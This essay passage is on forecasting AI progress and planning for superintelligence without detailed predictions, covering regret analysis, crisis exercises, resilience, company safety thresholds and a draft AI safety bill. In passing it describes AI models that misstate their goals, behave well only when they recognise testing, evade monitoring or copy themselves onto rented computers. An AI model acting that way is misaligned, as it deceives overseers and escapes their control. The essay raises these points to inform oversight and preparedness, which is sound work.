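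The questions about lists and networks are known as 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Computer scientists had assumed for years that no method could improve on the textbook exponents of 2 and 3, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard as well. An Anthropic model found faster methods. Alman and Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give the new exponents as 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a list of a million numbers, the gain for 3SUM is a factor of

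$$\left(10^6\right)^{2-1.9992} = 10^{0.0048} \approx 1.01,$$

or about 1%, ignoring the fixed costs of the new method, which could easily be larger than that. The experts were wrong about the mathematics, but a programmer who relied on their opinion would hardly notice.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch publishes a note he wrote two years earlier. It defends four assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly. AI has since refuted three of them, and the fourth, P ≠ NP, is still unproved. His main evidence for the 3SUM assumption, one of the three refuted, was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. Their failure is weak evidence that a more capable searcher would also fail. People would have the same kind of evidence for claiming that a superintelligence could not escape from a sealed computer.

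In one case, though, an expert had nearly found the machine's method. Virginia Vassilevska Williams had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false. She and a student tried the approach that later worked, but with the wrong ingredients, and left their notes unfinished in 2023. So the method was within human imagination, and people might have found it with more time.

Dates were even harder to forecast. In 2006 Gasarch expected somebody to prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 he expected a proof by 2026. He writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) that in January 2026 he was still thinking of another 10 to 20 years. Fortnow instead underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 he hoped that AI would one day fill in the details of his proofs, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*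 (2026) that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself.

These cases give limited support to Yudkowsky's claim that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing how a more capable agent will reach it. Whether a conjecture is true doesn't depend on who studies it, so Moshkovitz could be right about the answer without knowing anything about AI. Predicting that AI would *prove* the conjecture was a separate and much less certain forecast, because OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they received, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More*.

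Forecasting an agent's goals is a different task. OpenAI chose the problems, so everybody knew what its models were supposed to achieve. People disagree about what goal a superintelligence would have, and that goal depends on how developers train it. Software called Lean checked many of these proofs, but no equivalent exists for checking a machine's goals. A machine may give false answers about its goals, and it may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

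### What weaker systems can show

Forecasters have been fairly accurate when extending a measured trend by a year or so, but poor at predicting turning points. Extending trends could help them anticipate superintelligence, but it helps much less with predicting what happens afterwards, partly because the measurements rely on human performance. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with a professional's. Neither method can distinguish a machine that is slightly better than every human from one that is vastly better.

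Most of the forecasts of AI capability described here were too low, and forecasters who expect to raise their estimates again next year should raise them now. But the next error could be in the other direction. Naam's figures suggest that some people have already overcorrected, at least about AI's usefulness at work.

In the 2022 tournament, the more accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about the long-run danger from AI. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk, so the results give no reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse. The comparison used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

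The next large batch of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have been less wrong about the date, but the result won't show whether anyone can predict such a machine's goals.

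## Making plans without a detailed forecast

If forecasters can extend a trend by a year or so but can't see past a turning point, perhaps planners should stop relying on forecasts. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz proposed this in a paper on the social effects of nanotechnology. In a passage Bostrom quotes, they wrote that preparing for the future "obviously does not require accurate prediction". They thought it requires knowledge to act on, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time.

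Bostrom replied that all of these rely on prediction. Lessons from experience are useful only if they will still apply next time. Watching the present is pointless unless it reveals something about what comes next. Anyone designing an institution to cope well with change has to predict which kinds of institution will do so.

Crow and Sarewitz are right that planners can often manage without forecasts of particular events, but Bostrom is right that they still need some forecasts. The managers of an emergency department, for example, can staff it well without knowing who will come in tonight. But they rely on predictions so safe that nobody notices making them, such as that Saturday night will be busier than Tuesday morning, and that a drug that stopped bleeding last year will stop it this year.

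Plans made without a detailed forecast still depend on predictions that usually go unnoticed, and with superintelligence those predictions are doubtful. A plan to learn from experience depends on people surviving the experience, and a plan to monitor AI systems closely depends on the systems behaving the same way when nobody is monitoring them. Bostrom often favours flexible plans, but he adds that people can avoid some traps only by seeing them in advance.

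### Running the analysis backwards

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Analysts usually make a best estimate of the future and then look for the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that under deep uncertainty this leads to gridlock if people dispute the estimate, and to overconfidence if they accept one that turns out wrong. (This Popper is Steven, of the research institute RAND, not the philosopher.) Their alternative, robust decision making, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails:

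1. The people involved agree on their goals and options, and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how the plan performs each time.
3. They search the results for what the failures have in common.
4. They compare ways of changing the plan to prevent those failures, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures.

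In 2005 a water agency in southern California made a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and more damage than expected to imported water supplies. If the agency kept the plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted when the gap grew too large, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which reduced the number to 25.

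Nobody had estimated how likely each of the 200 cases was, so the plan's failure in 120 of them does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing. The agency could still see what would make the plan fail, and even customers who doubted climate change supported the new version.

RAND's other example is a law under which the American government shared insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to keep the law, and it did. Two government agencies calculated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the law saved money in most of the plausible range, because a future Congress would probably pay these owners something.

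RAND's analysts still relied on predictions. They used a model of how insurers and their customers behave, and started from a risk company's estimates of how likely attacks were. Nobody has a comparable model of a world with superintelligent machines. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios, because preparing for only the one to three most likely ones is often futile. That is good advice only if the model can produce the scenarios that matter, including whatever ends up going wrong.

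The water agency could also safely wait five years between checks. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 100,000-fold between checks five years apart.

### A table of regrets

One way to compare policies without probabilities is to calculate regret, the shortfall from the best policy in a given future. Suppose a government can wait, build resilience (the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them) or halt AI development. AI progress may be slow, fast and safe, or fast and dangerous. The table gives invented payoffs, with the regret in brackets:

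| Policy | Slow | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −100 (100) | 100 |
| Build resilience | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | −8 (8) | 8 |
| Halt | 0 (10) | 0 (7) | 0 (0) | 10 |

If progress is slow, for example, waiting is best and scores 10 points, so a government that halted would regret losing those 10 points. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should build resilience, and it can reach that conclusion without estimating how likely each future is.

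If the payoff for resilience in the dangerous future is −40 instead of −8, its largest regret rises to 40, and halting becomes the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This change happens as soon as the payoff drops below −10. So people who disagree about how much damage a dangerous machine could do to a well-prepared country will also disagree about the policy, and much of their dispute was already about that damage.

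The rule also ignores how unlikely the dangerous future might be. With the −40, it recommends halting even if that future has a one in a million chance. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and divides the rest equally between the other two, should expect resilience to pay

$$0.45 \times 8 + 0.45 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 40 = 2.75,$$

which is better than the 0 from halting. A planner who uses regret therefore still has to judge probabilities, if only to decide which futures are likely enough to include.

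A stranger problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose we add to the original table a crash programme of defences that pays −20 in both harmless futures and 5 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 30, so nobody would choose it. But the best payoff in the dangerous future is now 5, which raises the largest regret from resilience to 13. The largest regret from halting stays at 10, so halting replaces resilience as the best choice under this rule.

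Such a table is useful for working out what someone would have to believe to reject one option and choose another, as Lempert and colleagues recommend, but it would be a mistake to let it determine the decision. With the original options, someone who chooses to halt must believe that a dangerous AI would do more than 10 units of damage to a resilient country. That damage is still hard to estimate, but estimating it is a narrower problem than predicting what the world will look like after superintelligence.

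### Robust planning for an AI crisis

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the principles of robust decision making to AI, using human judgment instead of a computer model. They consider four kinds of crisis: people lose control of an AI, or somebody uses AI to seize power, carry out a biological attack or launch a cyberattack. For each kind, they look for scenarios that differ as much as possible, covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then ask which government capabilities would help in each scenario, whether officials could use them in time, and whether anything else could replace them.

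Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it is willing to accept. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use could do so in 32%.

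In this small pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and it calls its ranking tentative. It is also unsurprising that coordination helps a little in nearly every crisis. The exception seems more important to me than the agreement, because a government that prepared only what is useful everywhere might be very well organised but unable to stop anything.

### Rehearsing a crisis

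Scenario exercises need less foresight than most other tools, because participants only have to imagine a scenario, not believe that it will happen. For example, officials can ask today who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers switched off. If the officials can't answer, they have learned something useful, however unlikely the scenario is.

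The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, in which AI progress variously slows, continues or takes off. The full document, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, offers them as a shared baseline for planning across government, not as predictions. The scenarios include risks that Britain's official risk assessment leaves out. According to Mengesha and colleagues, that assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely.

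In the United States, RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI". RAND's Rich Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Each exercise presents a national crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a biological scenario to propose better disease surveillance, closer monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and more intelligence work.

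The choice of scenarios can still mislead planners. American emergency planners once used 15 scenarios to work out what capabilities the country needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the resulting list focused heavily on terrorism. Choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible reduces this problem, though planners can vary only the features they have thought of.

Exercises are also a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. A person has to play the machine and, like a novelist, invent the moves of a smarter mind. The pace is also unrealistic. RAND's exercises last two hours, in which a machine running at the speed Vinge imagined could do the equivalent of more than 200 years of human thinking. An exercise may therefore show that the human side is unprepared, but a good performance is weak evidence that people would win.

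### Absorbing the damage

Resilience is attractive because the same preparation can help against many causes of harm. A hospital that can treat patients without its computer network is better off after a storm or a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Its managers need to foresee what might stop working, but not why. People with very different expectations of AI therefore support resilience. MacAskill and Moorhouse want measures that help in many futures, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience even though they expect AI to be a normal technology. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country competing in AI should make resilience a core part of its strategy.

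In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) adds that even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If safeguards stop 99% of serious threats and the threats are independent, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds 50% after 69 threats. Yet AI companies' safety policies are almost entirely about prevention. Mengesha thinks this is because everyone benefits from a society that recovers quickly, but only a few have to slow down or pay for spare capacity.

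Resilience can require more foresight than it seems to. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for an influenza pandemic. But the preparations worked badly against COVID because the planners had not allowed for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. They had misjudged one feature of a fairly familiar kind of threat.

A response with many essential parts is also fragile. In some of the scenarios where people lose control of an AI, Mengesha and colleagues judged 12 of their 13 capabilities indispensable. If each has a 90% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 12 work is

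$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28,$$

or 28%.

Checks on a superintelligence might not fail independently either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligence with limited authority to govern. Courts, regulators and voters normally check power separately, but Rost argues that their checks would start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to understand and assess what the machine does. If three checks each miss 10% of abuses, 0.1% get past all three when the checks are independent, but the figure could be 10% when all three rely on the same misunderstanding.

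Rost thinks better design could solve some of these problems, but resilience still works best against accidents and against attackers who are not much cleverer than the defenders. When change is fast, a second shock may arrive before anyone has recovered from the first. Resilience is also no help against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Whether the payoff in the regret table should be −8 or −40 depends mainly on how far the danger is from the limits of what resilience can handle.

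### Commitments that wait for a measurement

Triggered commitments, such as the if-then promises that many AI companies have made, are supposed to replace forecasts with measurements. A company that makes one doesn't have to predict when the triggering event will happen, but it still has to know which event to watch for, how to measure it and which response will work.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a commitment of this kind, and its threshold concerns the pace of AI progress. The company meets the threshold if a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline pace, provided that AI plausibly accounts for much of the difference and the acceleration looks likely to continue. (It can also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost.)

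In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

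The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. That seems wise, because by the time a test shows that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already finished. But the commitment now depends on a forecast, which a measured trigger was meant to avoid. Outsiders also cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions stopped METR from publishing its forecasts for future models.

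In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below the threshold of 2. METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. When careful people with the same data can't tell whether a threshold has been crossed, a company that prefers not to act will usually be able to find a reason not to.

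Mengesha reports that this kind of doubt also weakens cooperation. In experiments based on climate change, players put money into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position when they are unsure both where the danger starts and what their rivals will do.

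The response to the trigger matters at least as much as the trigger itself. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording important AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and machines, and testing more systematically whether its models have the right goals. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Better monitoring is useful, but it won't give anyone more time if research continues at the same speed.

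Mengesha proposes a public registry to make such commitments firmer. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans that specify what would trigger action and what they would then do. They might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could help with broken promises and conflicting plans, but not with triggers that go off too late.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. But its finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested is a reason to set thresholds low. Low thresholds leave some room for error. They also cause more false alarms, which Mengesha notes create pressure to relax the rules.

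### Laws that take time to start

A law can give a government powers that no company would give it voluntarily, but laws are slow to pass and implement. In November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI. One of them, Sara Jacobs, promises that the law "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

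The discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three rival bills. One of the others, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases a model. Testing before internal use matters if machines are speeding up AI research, because a company could use a model for that research without ever releasing it.

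Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If METR's doubling time held for that long, the length of task that AI can complete would grow by a factor of

$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32.$$

Starting from 27 hours, that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Even if Congress passed the law today, most of it wouldn't take effect until mid-2028, and the AI 2027 forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They may well be wrong, but a law meant to work without a detailed forecast shouldn't depend on their being wrong.

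The delay gives a regulator the time it needs to hire people and write sensible standards. The draft partly makes up for the delay by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. This power requires little foresight from Congress, but somebody has to recognise the emergency. If the evaluators start late, the Secretary might have to rely on the companies for the warning.

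The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. Planners would then have some control over the speed of change instead of having to guess it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled only once a year, for example, it would grow about 2.8-fold in 18 months instead of 32-fold. Regulators, companies and courts would have more time to find out what was going wrong and respond.

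Enforcing a speed limit on AI progress requires a way to measure its speed, though, and the dispute over the 1.97 figure shows how hard that is. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a company whose computing power stayed fixed could still make very fast progress because software also improves, tenfold a year by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. A limit on capabilities would cover that progress, but only if the tests can detect it.
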